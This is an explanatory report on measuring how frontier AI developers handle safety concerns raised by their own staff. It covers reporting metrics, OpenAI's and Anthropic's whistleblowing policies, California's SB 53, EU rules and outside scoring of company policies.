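# Measuring how well AI developers handle safety concerns raised by their own staff

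## What internal concern reporting is and what could be measured

In internal concern reporting, people who work for an organisation tell someone inside it about a danger or a breach of rules they have noticed. A concern is a worry that a worker could report about safety, or about a breach of the law or of the company's own safety commitments. In this report, "reporter" means a person who has raised a concern, inside or outside the organisation, and never a journalist. The usual term in law and research is "whistleblower". An internal channel is any route the organisation provides for raising concerns, such as a manager, a hotline, an ombudsperson or a board committee.

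Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published very little about how well their internal reporting channels work. Most of the numbers on the subject therefore come from nuclear regulation, health care, aviation, finance and public service.

### One concern, from discovery to aftermath

In an invented case, an engineer at a frontier developer is preparing the documents for a release nine days away. The company has publicly promised to run a dangerous-capability test on every new model, which checks whether the model could give real help to someone who wants to do serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon. She finds no result in the log because nobody ran the test on this model. The release document shows a score, but somebody copied it from the previous model.

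Every later step depends on her noticing the problem. If she had pasted the score into her summary without opening the log, as a busy person might, there would be no concern to report. People can also see a problem without recognizing it as one. For example, she could have assumed that a senior colleague had waived the test for a good reason. A useful measure is the share of staff who say, when asked, that they saw a safety problem in the past year. This share is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on both how many problems there are and how alert people are.

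Next she has to decide whether to tell anyone. She may expect that a report would change nothing, or that her manager, who wants the release out on time, would hold it against her at her next review. She may not know whom to tell. The relevant measure is the reporting rate, which is the number of people who reported a problem divided by the number who noticed it. If four engineers noticed the copied score and one reported it, the rate is 25%.

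Suppose she mentions it to her manager at the end of a meeting about something else, and he promises to look into it. Receipt can fail unnoticed if he forgets, or takes the remark for ordinary technical talk, and no one writes it down. To detect this, an evaluator would want to know what share of concerns told to managers reaches the company's central case log.

A concern that reaches the log needs an investigation. The company might assign it to the person who signed off the release document, or to someone in human resources who cannot read a test log. It might also investigate well but take five weeks, finishing a month after the model's release. Measuring the days from receipt to finding would identify that last problem, provided one also checks whether the finding came before the harm became hard to undo.

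The company then decides whether she was right and what to do about it. Managers may accept the finding and release the model anyway, or an investigator may look for a reason to clear a colleague. The usual measure is the substantiation rate, the share of closed cases in which the investigation found the concern at least partly justified. A very low rate can mean that staff report trivial concerns or that investigators are reluctant to find fault. The rate also doesn't show whether anyone went back and ran the test.

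Suppose the company did run it, and delayed the release by two days to do so. If no one tells the engineer, she sees only a short, unexplained delay and may reasonably conclude that her report had no effect. The share of reporters who learned the outcome of their case would show how common this is.

The effects of raising a concern can last for years. Retaliation, or reprisal, is harm done to someone because they raised a concern, and it ranges from dismissal to quiet exclusion. The engineer, for example, might only be left out of planning meetings for the next release. One could count how many people who raised concerns have left or lost responsibilities two years later, and compare them with colleagues in similar jobs. Without that comparison the count means little, because people in this industry change employers often.

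### Why the inside route matters at AI developers

No outsider could have found the copied score, and current demands for better reporting channels start from that problem. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), published on 4 June 2024, argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their protections work, and have only weak obligations to share it. Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind; six withheld their names. They asked companies for four commitments. First, a company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits, such as shares an employee has already earned. Second, it should provide a verifiably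 anonymous process for current and former employees to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Third, it should support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets are protected. Fourth, it should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories considered ordinary whistleblower protection too narrow because it centres on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The skipped test is an example, since a company can break its own promise without breaking a law. (The next section sets out what the law now requires.) In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, later defined the kind of concern he meant without referring to the law, as an argument that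 a system is causing harm now or could cause it in the future.

In the fourth request, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should take their concerns there first. Until then, they should remain free to go to the public. Someone therefore has to judge whether a given process is adequate, and the letter gives no test for this beyond anonymity and the list of recipients. OpenAI's reply shows why a test is needed. *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, says a company spokesperson answered that employees already had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. It also says that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, explained that current OpenAI employees withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Both statements can be true, because a hotline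 can exist and go unused, and someone who trusts it may still be afraid to sign a public letter.

Internal reporting also matters because people with something to report seem to try it first. The evidence for this comes from finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, pays people whose information leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million. In its report on fiscal year 2021, the SEC (2022) counted 108 award recipients. About 60% were current or former insiders of the entity they reported. Of those insiders, more than 75% had raised the matter internally before going to the SEC, or had understood that a supervisor or the compliance staff already knew. This figure circulates as "three-quarters of award recipients", but it applies only to the insiders.

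So the three-quarters is a share of the insiders only, roughly 49 people out of 65, or about 45% of everyone who received an award. Leaving out the rest is fair, since a defrauded investor or an outside analyst has no internal channel to use. But the figure includes some people who never reported internally and only believed that the company knew about the problem, and the SEC did not count them separately.

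The figure also covers only people whose information was good enough to win a case. Taking part in an internal reporting system can raise an award, so applicants have a reason to report internally and to say they did. People whose companies fixed the problem after an internal report had less reason to go to the SEC at all. The figure therefore cannot show how often internal reporting succeeds. It does support the narrower claim that when insiders gave the regulator information that held up, someone responsible at the company usually already had it, at least as the insiders understood things.

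Newer figures are hard to find. In the SEC's report on fiscal year 2019, seven of eight award recipients had reported to the company, so the yearly numbers can be very small. *Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023), a law professor's comparison of the annual reports, found that they all gave the share who reported internally first until the Commission dropped it, without explanation, from the report on fiscal year 2022. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) does not give it either. It is uncertain whether the pattern holds at AI developers. An AI engineer with a safety concern that involves no breach of law may have no regulator to turn to and no prospect of an award, which probably makes internal reporting more important, though it could also push people towards the press.

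### Four properties of a healthy system

A reporting system is healthy when people report what they notice, the organisation handles reports competently, reporters learn the result, and reporters come to no harm. Each of these needs its own measurement, because a system can do well on one and badly on another.

An anonymous hotline is the simplest example of how protecting the person who reports a concern can make the concern harder to investigate and answer. A report is anonymous if nobody, including the recipient, can link it to a person, and confidential if the recipient knows who made it and promises not to tell. Anonymity protects better against retaliation. But if the engineer leaves an anonymous message and the hotline has no way to write back, the investigator cannot ask her which log she looked at or tell her what the investigation found.

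In real cases too, people willing to report concerns have met different responses. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) describes a person whose persistent internal reporting led the employer to investigate and then report itself to the Commission, which later paid that person more than $37 million. The internal channel worked, although "persistent" suggests that one attempt was not enough. In October 2020, the Commission awarded $114 million to someone who had also repeatedly reported concerns internally, then went to the authorities, and suffered what the SEC called "serious personal and professional hardships". Both people were willing to report, so a measure of willingness alone would not distinguish the two companies.

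### Concerns that leave no record

The main difficulty is that case logs omit concerns nobody raises. Two developers could each log two concerns in a year, even if staff at one noticed two problems and staff at the other noticed forty. A few of the 38 unreported problems may be discovered after an accident, but only the people who kept quiet know about the rest, so the only way to count those is to ask staff.

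That calls for a workforce survey, which covers all staff, including those who never reported anything. The employees whose answers matter most have the most reason to be careful. Some will not respond, which produces non-response bias, the error that arises when people who do not answer a survey differ from those who do. Others will respond but leave out what they saw. Researchers have designed survey methods for this situation. In hard garbling, for instance, the survey randomly changes a share of "no" answers to "yes", so a recorded "yes" does not prove that the person gave that answer.

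People who did report are easier to find. A reporter survey, also called a complainant outcome survey, asks them how the organisation handled the concern and what followed. Its results depend heavily on whether "satisfied" refers to the procedure or the result. Reporters are satisfied with the procedure if they think the company treated them properly, and with the result if the company did what they wanted. Suppose the investigator shows the engineer that another team had run the test after all and filed it under a different model name. She was wrong about the facts and the release goes ahead, but she may still be satisfied with the procedure because someone competent looked into her concern quickly and explained what they found. A well-run system will often have to disappoint people about the result, because some concerns are mistaken.

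Someone who raises a concern can also get a hearing but no result. Kokotajlo told readers of the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that in 2023 he had urged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but nothing much changed. A single question about overall satisfaction would not separate the hearing from the result. Nor would it show how the company handled his argument, whether by weighing and rejecting it or by simply letting it drop. The person who raised the concern often cannot tell which happened.

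Most kinds of evidence cover only a few of the seven stages, and their gaps fall in different places.

| Kind of evidence | Stages it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies | What the company promises from receipt to aftermath | Whether anyone keeps the promises |
| Case records | Receipt, investigation, decision; sometimes the answer | Everything that nobody reported or logged |
| Reporter surveys | Receipt to aftermath, as the reporter experienced them | People who stayed silent; reporters who do not respond |
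| Workforce surveys | Noticing and deciding; for those who reported, also the answer and aftermath | Answers that fear distorts |
| Protected survey methods, such as hard garbling | Noticing, deciding and aftermath, as totals for a group | Details of any single case |
| Follow-up studies | Aftermath, over months or years | How the organisation handled the concern |
| Individual cases | Potentially all seven, for one person | How typical the case is; most become public because something went wrong |
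| Outside tests, interviews and inspections | Receipt and answer through test reports; noticing and deciding through interviews | Rare or slow events, including most retaliation |

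## How reporting systems at AI developers are designed and what the law requires

Each feature of a reporting system is meant to prevent a specific failure, and most features also have drawbacks. AI developers and lawmakers have chosen quite different combinations of features, and only some of these choices produce records that anyone could check later.

### Design features and their costs

An organisation needs several channels because any one recipient may be the problem. The engineer in the invented case told only her manager, who wanted the release out on time. If she had also told a compliance team or a hotline, the concern would not have been dropped when he forgot it. But more channels also give a concern more places to get lost. When human resources, lawyers and security staff each keep their own list, nobody can count the concerns, and three reports about the same missing test can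 look unrelated. All the channels therefore have to feed one log, which must include what people tell their managers in conversation. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025), a journalist who worked on Edward Snowden's documents says that most whistleblowers he has dealt with first raised the matter informally, generally more than once, then tried an official channel, and came to the press last. He meets only people whose earlier attempts failed, so he cannot say how often such attempts fail, but the informal ones are clearly worth recording.

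A two-way anonymous line fixes the worst defect of a simple hotline by letting the investigator ask the reporter questions. The reporter typically gets a case number and a password for a website where the questions are posted, so the exchange depends on the reporter returning to the site. The line also protects anonymity less than it seems to when few people could have known the facts. If only four people opened a test log, for example, the investigator's first question about it may reveal who made the report. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, advises companies to protect anonymity throughout an investigation and, where investigators know the reporter's name, to have them keep it from everyone else.

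Someone who receives every report can suppress the ones about himself. The remedy is to name a second recipient who does not answer to the accused person. If the accused is the chief executive, that recipient has to be the board or one of its committees. But directors may meet only a few times a year, and many would need help to understand a test log.

Investigators need technical competence for the same reason. Debevoise suggests including people with AI expertise on the team or giving the team consultants who have it. But the people who understand the log best often work beside whoever skipped the test. Outside lawyers can provide some independence, and Debevoise adds that involving them may strengthen the company's claim to legal privilege. Privilege can let a company withhold the investigation file, which helps the company but hinders anyone trying to evaluate the system.

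A deadline for acknowledging reports reveals any that never arrived, and a deadline for feedback reveals stalled investigations. Debevoise warns that slow answers frustrate people and make them more likely to take a complaint outside the company. Under a 2024 pilot programme, the US Department of Justice presumes that it will not prosecute a company that reports its own suspected crimes within 120 days of an internal complaint, if the company also meets other conditions. A company can meet a response deadline with a holding message, however, and a 30-day limit is too long when a concern is about a release nine days away, so somebody has to sort concerns by urgency when they come in.

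An appeal lets a second person catch a wrong finding. Without one, a reporter who thinks the investigator misread the evidence can only drop the concern or take it outside the company. But appeals take time, and they reopen the case for a colleague whom the first investigator cleared. Explaining the finding well probably prevents many appeals. Debevoise notes that a reporter may have a valid concern but lack the wider context, and suggests explaining the costs and risks of the alternatives. A company can also use that conversation to talk someone out of a sound concern.

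The last feature is monitoring for retaliation after the case closes. Someone contacts the reporter at intervals, and ideally also compares the reporter's reviews, pay and assignments with those of colleagues. This requires a list of reporters, which is itself sensitive and cannot include anonymous ones. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for developers to publish their policies, states in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. But an employer can hardly punish a report it does not know about, and the figure leaves out everyone who reported internally and came to no harm, so it does not show how likely an internal reporter is to face retaliation.

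### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI first published a policy on staff concerns in October 2024, after a public row over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Under the revised version of 12 January 2026, OpenAI sorts concerns into two kinds and handles them differently (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's policy defines misconduct as a breach of law, regulation or company policy, or a health and safety risk in the workplace. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society, even if nothing has been breached. The listed examples include weak mitigations for known risks, gaps in launch processes, and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for testing models and handling dangerous capabilities. This definition is about as broad as the one Saunders proposed, and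 it addresses the complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter that ordinary protection focuses on illegal activity. A report is in good faith if the reporter reasonably believes it, even if it turns out to be wrong. Knowingly false reports are not protected.

OpenAI lets people report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. For safety concerns, it prefers "normal business channels", such as discussions during research or before a launch, because resolving these concerns takes a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable with that, or thinks the issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. OpenAI also expects managers to pass issues on promptly. According to OpenAI's (2026) announcement of the policy, the Integrity Line has run around the clock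 since April 2024. Staff can use it to exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, and OpenAI states that it cannot access metadata that would identify the reporter.

Starting with ordinary discussion is sensible, since most disagreements about a model's safety are technical and colleagues can settle them. But it makes compliance's log of concerns harder to interpret. Compliance tracks each concern that reaches it, and these will mostly be the ones that discussion did not settle. A small number of entries could mean that teams resolve problems well among themselves, or that people give up before going to compliance.

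OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and routes the report to an investigating team, usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people, decides whether someone broke a law or policy, and discusses the findings with the appropriate manager to agree on the outcome. The person who made the report gets an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and later hears about the outcome as far as privacy and legal duties allow. OpenAI may also inform the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious.

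The procedure for safety concerns includes none of these dates. Compliance works with subject-matter experts to determine whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They may conclude that this is the case, or escalate the issue to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance tells the reporter when the review has ended. Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI says the team communicates outcomes "to the extent appropriate" and warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction.

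There is a reasonable case for this design, because careful people often disagree about whether a safeguard is strong enough, and a compliance officer should not overrule the company's safety experts. But the review has to establish only whether the right people decided with enough information, not whether the danger is real. OpenAI could therefore calculate a substantiation rate for safety concerns only if Compliance went beyond the published procedure and recorded whether each danger was real.

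Which of the two categories a concern falls into therefore makes a large difference to how it is handled. OpenAI counts "intentional violations" of its policies on AI safety as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework among the safety concerns. If the invented engineer worked at OpenAI and someone had copied the old score on purpose, she would presumably be reporting misconduct and could expect an acknowledgement, an investigator and an update within 30 days. If the copying was a mistake, she might get only the review. She can't know which it was when she makes the report, and finding out would require an investigation. An evaluator should ask how many concerns Compliance placed in each category and who decided.

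OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action that is taken because someone used their rights under the policy or is intended to discourage people from raising concerns. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and subtler patterns such as deliberately isolating a person. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs some such exception, because otherwise anyone who reported a concern would be immune from criticism. But disputes tend to arise over whether the exception applies, since a manager can see a poor review six months after a report as performance management while the person who made the report sees it as punishment.

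OpenAI's misconduct procedure allows, but does not require, the company to contact the person who reported a concern 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask about retaliation. This follow-up applies to "certain types of concerns", and the policy names retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace. Six weeks after the investigation closes, an engineer who reported a concern might not yet have had a performance review or noticed that she was being left out of planning meetings.

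The general part of the policy includes no appeal process. It also names no alternative recipient for complaints about Compliance or the chief executive, though it does provide for a conflict-of-interest check and the possible involvement of board committees. Transformer criticised the earlier version because the channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The new version puts Compliance in charge of the Integrity Line, but OpenAI does not say in it whom Compliance reports to.

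Staff may always report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, but the examples of misconduct include leaks to the media. OpenAI also still forbids revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Nothing in the general policy corresponds to the letter's fourth request, that companies tolerate public disclosure once other processes have failed.

### Anthropic, and the companies that have published less

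In November 2025 Anthropic still had not published its whistleblowing policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, Anthropic had named its three main reporting channels on its website. It had also told the institute in a survey whom the policy covered and how it protected confidentiality. A month later it published the rules for one kind of concern, suspected noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published commitments on managing severe risks from its models.

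According to AIWI, reports at that point could be anonymous and went through the outside provider NAVEX to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. Reports about his own behaviour went to the company's president instead. The policy was written for employees and board members, but seemed to let research partners and organisations that evaluate models use the channel too. Other misconduct fell under policies that Anthropic had not made public.

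If the missing test were an RSP commitment, the engineer's concern would clearly fall under this policy, whether or not anyone meant to skip the test. A danger that the RSP does not mention would fit the policy poorly. OpenAI's definition would easily cover such a danger, though the procedure behind it is weaker. The two companies also send reports to different people. Anthropic's officer should understand a test log better than a compliance team would, but reports that the company has broken the RSP often concern work he is responsible for. The route to the president helps only when the reporter, or whoever opens the report, recognises that the officer's conduct is at issue.

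Anthropic has also promised to verify compliance with the policy through monitoring and through internal and external reviews. AIWI considers it the first frontier developer to promise this publicly. OpenAI's policy contains no similar promise. AIWI did not know what Anthropic would measure or who would do the reviews. It suggests publishing the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation, and how satisfied the people who report concerns are with the process.

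As of 18 December 2025, AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral as having published no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, responded when Transformer asked whether they would publish one. One AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, answered the group's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. An unpublished policy may still be good, and AIWI stresses that a company can be open about a poor system. Outsiders cannot hold a company to a policy they cannot see, which is the main drawback of not publishing it. Employees may also look for the policy only once they are already in trouble.

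### California's SB 53

In the invented case, the company broke a public promise, which might not have been illegal until recently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, changed this for the largest companies. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the company promised the test in that framework, skipping it is now a violation. Publishing the copied score could also be a violation, because the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It makes an exception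 for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for telling certain people about such a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent the disclosure. The employee may tell the state Attorney General, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and other covered employees who have the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law therefore protects a remark to a manager but probably not one to a friend on another team.

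The law defines a covered employee narrowly, as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a person being hurt because a developer lost control of a model. An engineer who runs dangerous-capability tests surely qualifies. One who only prepares release documents may not, and contractors do not appear in the definition. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, still protects employees outside the definition who report legal violations to the government or inside the company. Breaking the framework is now a legal violation, so section 1102.5 also protects employees who report that.

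Under SB 53, a concern about danger alone must involve a catastrophic risk, meaning one that threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading control. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written while SB 53 was still a bill, gives the example of a model that offers highly effective guidance for terrorist attacks with conventional explosives, which the bill didn't cover. The final law lowered the bill's casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, but its closed list of harms still omits conventional explosives.

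The timing of the engineer's warning may also weaken her protection, because the law requires an employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the developer "has violated" it. During the nine days before the release, the company may not have violated anything yet, unless its framework required the test by then. Read literally, the law protects her better after the release than before it, when her warning could still change the release. A court might well read the law more broadly, since the California Legislature directed that the act "shall be liberally construed".

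Large frontier developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. This in effect requires two-way messaging, because a one-way hotline cannot deliver updates. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. OpenAI's published policy mentions the law only in its passage on outside authorities and does not provide for monthly updates. OpenAI may meet the duty through a separate procedure for covered employees, so an evaluator should ask to see any such procedure.

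A covered employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Courts can also halt the company's action while the case is pending, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so. The law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply to other failures, such as breaking the framework or making false statements, but not to a missing or neglected internal reporting process.

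### The European rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) sets deadlines that California law does not. A company with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. It must tell the reporter what action it has taken or plans to take, and why, so only telling them that a review has concluded would not be enough. The company must also name an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. OpenAI assigns this role to Compliance in the EU appendix to its policy.

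The appendix also shows that the Directive protects a much wider group than California's law does, including former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and volunteers. OpenAI tells its staff that the Directive may protect someone who goes public after reporting internally or to an authority and seeing no appropriate action within the required time. A reporter may therefore need the date of the acknowledgement as evidence. Three months is far too long for most decisions about a release, but the Directive can also protect immediate publication where there is an imminent danger to the public.

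Like section 1102.5, the Directive protects reports about breaches of law, specifically EU law in certain fields. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, extends that protection to reports of infringements of the Act. It also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so reporting a danger that the developer ignored may count as reporting a breach. In November 2025, the EU opened a secure tool for whistleblowers to report concerns about AI, according to Transformer.

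The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closest to addressing whether reporting works. Under Measure 8.3, signatories agree to promote a healthy risk culture. One example of an indicator is anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks and know the channels for doing so. Others are that people actively use the internal channels, that the company acts on reports appropriately, that it tells workers about the whistleblower policy every year, and that it does not retaliate against those who share information about systemic risks. The Code sets no target for any of these, so if a company reported that 60% of its staff feel comfortable raising concerns, the measure would give no basis for judging whether that is good.

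### Who can see the records

| Duty | Record it creates | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: anonymous internal process | The concern and the date it arrived | Staff who handle the case |
| SB 53: monthly update | Dated messages on the investigation and the company's actions | The reporter and the company |
| SB 53: quarterly sharing | Concerns and responses, as given to the leadership | Officers and directors, except those accused |
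| SB 53: notice of rights | A yearly acknowledgement from each covered employee, unless the company displays notices instead | The company and the employee |
| SB 53: Attorney General's yearly summary, from 2027 | Anonymised totals of covered employees' reports that the Attorney General has reviewed | The Legislature and the governor |
| EU Directive: acknowledgement and feedback | Dated entries for each report | The reporter and authorised staff |
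| Code of Practice, Measure 8.3 | Survey results and evidence of channel use, if the company collects them | The company, and anyone it chooses to show |

The yearly summary is the only one of these that the law routinely sends outside the company, and it leaves out most of what happens inside. It covers reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so a concern that an employee raised internally and the company resolved would not normally appear. A developer could therefore have no reports in the summary either because its staff trust the internal channel or because they are too frightened to tell anybody. The totals may also give little detail, because the Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, which could be a lot when there are only a few reports from a few companies. Outsiders cannot get the reports through a public-records request,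 because the California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act.

Directors are much better placed to judge how the company handles concerns. They should receive the concerns and the responses every quarter, so they can count cases, see how long answers took and ask what changed. Staff who raised concerns could also say in a survey whether each monthly update arrived and whether it contained anything new, which would test the company's compliance without opening any case files.

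### Other state laws and the bills in Congress

Outside California, protection depends on where a person works. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this with the far narrower test in SB 53. In New York, someone fired after raising AI risks may be able to sue under section 740 of the state's Labor Law, according to Debevoise. These statutes give people grounds to sue but do not provide a public count of the concerns raised.

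No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, although several cover particular industries. Federal law does give immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. An employee who shows the government internal test results about a danger that breaks no law cannot count on that immunity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) makes the same complaint as the "Right to Warn" letter, that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct. Koch founded AIWI, so the article comes from campaigners for stronger protection, but the limit on trade-secret immunity supports their complaint.

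The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, would narrow the gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover reports of security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. The last category matters most here because it would let employees report how their company responds to a danger. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill, adds that it would protect workers who warn their own boss, and that workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the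 bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

A proposal in the House of Representatives could override California's whistleblower rules for AI developers. The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 combined whistleblower protections with a three-year bar on state laws about how companies develop models (Semafor, *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*). They have since split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, was waiting for a committee hearing, which Obernolte hoped to get in November, and that the bills could go to a floor vote together in December. Trahan's office expects the package to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Whether that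 would include SB 53's whistleblower chapter depends on the final wording. If it did, California's yearly summaries, which begin in January 2027, could stop before there were enough of them to compare.

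## Outside scoring of written policies

Outsiders cannot see a developer's case log, so they have to compare companies using published documents and whatever the companies agree to tell them. Three non-profits have turned this material into scores or ratings: the Future of Life Institute, AIWI and SaferAI, which studies how AI companies manage risk. Their results are much better evidence of what a company promises to people who raise concerns than of how it treats them.

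### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, three of which concern whistleblowing.

For the transparency indicator, the institute checks what anyone can read without a login. The lowest tier is no information, the middle tier is fragments of a policy, and the highest is a full policy, ideally with results such as the number of reports, appeal rates and the satisfaction of reporters. For policy quality, it scores 29 criteria from 0 to 10, in five groups: reporting channels, protection against retaliation, investigation, governance of the system (measurement, record-keeping, training and audits), and provisions specific to AI. Most of the criteria come from international standards and the EU's Whistleblower Directive.

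The track-record indicator covers lawsuits, press reports, non-disclosure agreements and departures over safety. Under the institute's notes on best practice, at least 70% of staff should agree in an anonymised survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and there should be no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. The EU's Code of Practice suggests similar surveys but sets no such figure.

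Because companies publish so little, the institute also sends them a questionnaire with 16 questions on whistleblowing. Some are about whether a policy exists, who oversees it, and whether investigators need management's approval to start. Others are about which concerns and people the policy covers, who can receive reports, how anonymity works, and when a reporter may go outside the company. The rest are about investigators' technical expertise, deadlines, forbidden forms of retaliation and the penalties for it, and agreements that might keep people quiet.

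None of the 16 questions covers how many concerns staff raised, how long the answers took, or what happened to the reporters. Yet one of the 29 criteria is regular measurement of such things, including retaliation incidents and reporter satisfaction, and the institute gives 0 wherever it has no information. A developer that measures all this privately will therefore get 0 on that criterion unless it volunteers information in a comment box.

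The institute gives the 29 scores. A panel of seven outside experts then reviews them with the rest of the evidence, and those who cover governance and accountability each give a company one letter grade for the whole area. They decide how to weigh the indicators, which include the company's legal structure. Anthropic's B, OpenAI's C, Google DeepMind's C- and Meta's D+ therefore cover more than their reporting systems, and the 29 scores are more useful for judging those systems.

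### What the average hides

A company's overall score for policy quality is the average of its five group scores. In the previous edition, published in December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 7 for channels, 7 for protections, 1 for investigation, 0 for governance and 9 for AI provisions. These scores average 4.8, but the published figure is 4.7 because the institute averaged the unrounded scores (6.75, 7.14, 0.8, 0 and 9).

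Anthropic scored high on who may report, what they may report and what protection they have, but low on what happens once a report arrives. Averaging only the investigation and governance scores gives Anthropic (0.8 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.4 and Meta 1.1, even though Meta's overall score was less than half of Anthropic's.

| Company | Published overall score, 2025 | Investigation and governance only, 2025 | Published overall score, 2026 | Investigation and governance only, 2026 |
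|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The narrower score is not necessarily better, since a company with poor channels will have few reports to investigate. But weighting the five groups equally is also a choice, and it oddly makes each of the four AI criteria count twice as much as each of the eight channel criteria.

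The institute publishes every score, so anyone can redo these sums, and some of them are wrong. In the 2026 table, Google has 10 on all four AI criteria but 9 for the group. Correcting this would raise its overall score from 5.6 to 5.8 and put it ahead of Anthropic. The 2026 totals for xAI and Mistral also don't match their individual scores. The order of the top three companies means little, because the gaps between them are a few tenths of a point, about the same size as the errors.

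### What changed between the two editions

In the December 2025 edition, all eight companies scored 0 on two criteria: effectiveness metrics, which include reporter satisfaction and retaliation incidents, and monitoring for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation. Those scores had not changed by summer 2026, and Mistral, a new addition, also scored 0 on both. OpenAI offers an optional check 30 to 45 days after a case closes, which is far too early to meet the 12-month standard. Meta's 10 for training was the only score above 0 in the whole governance group in 2026.

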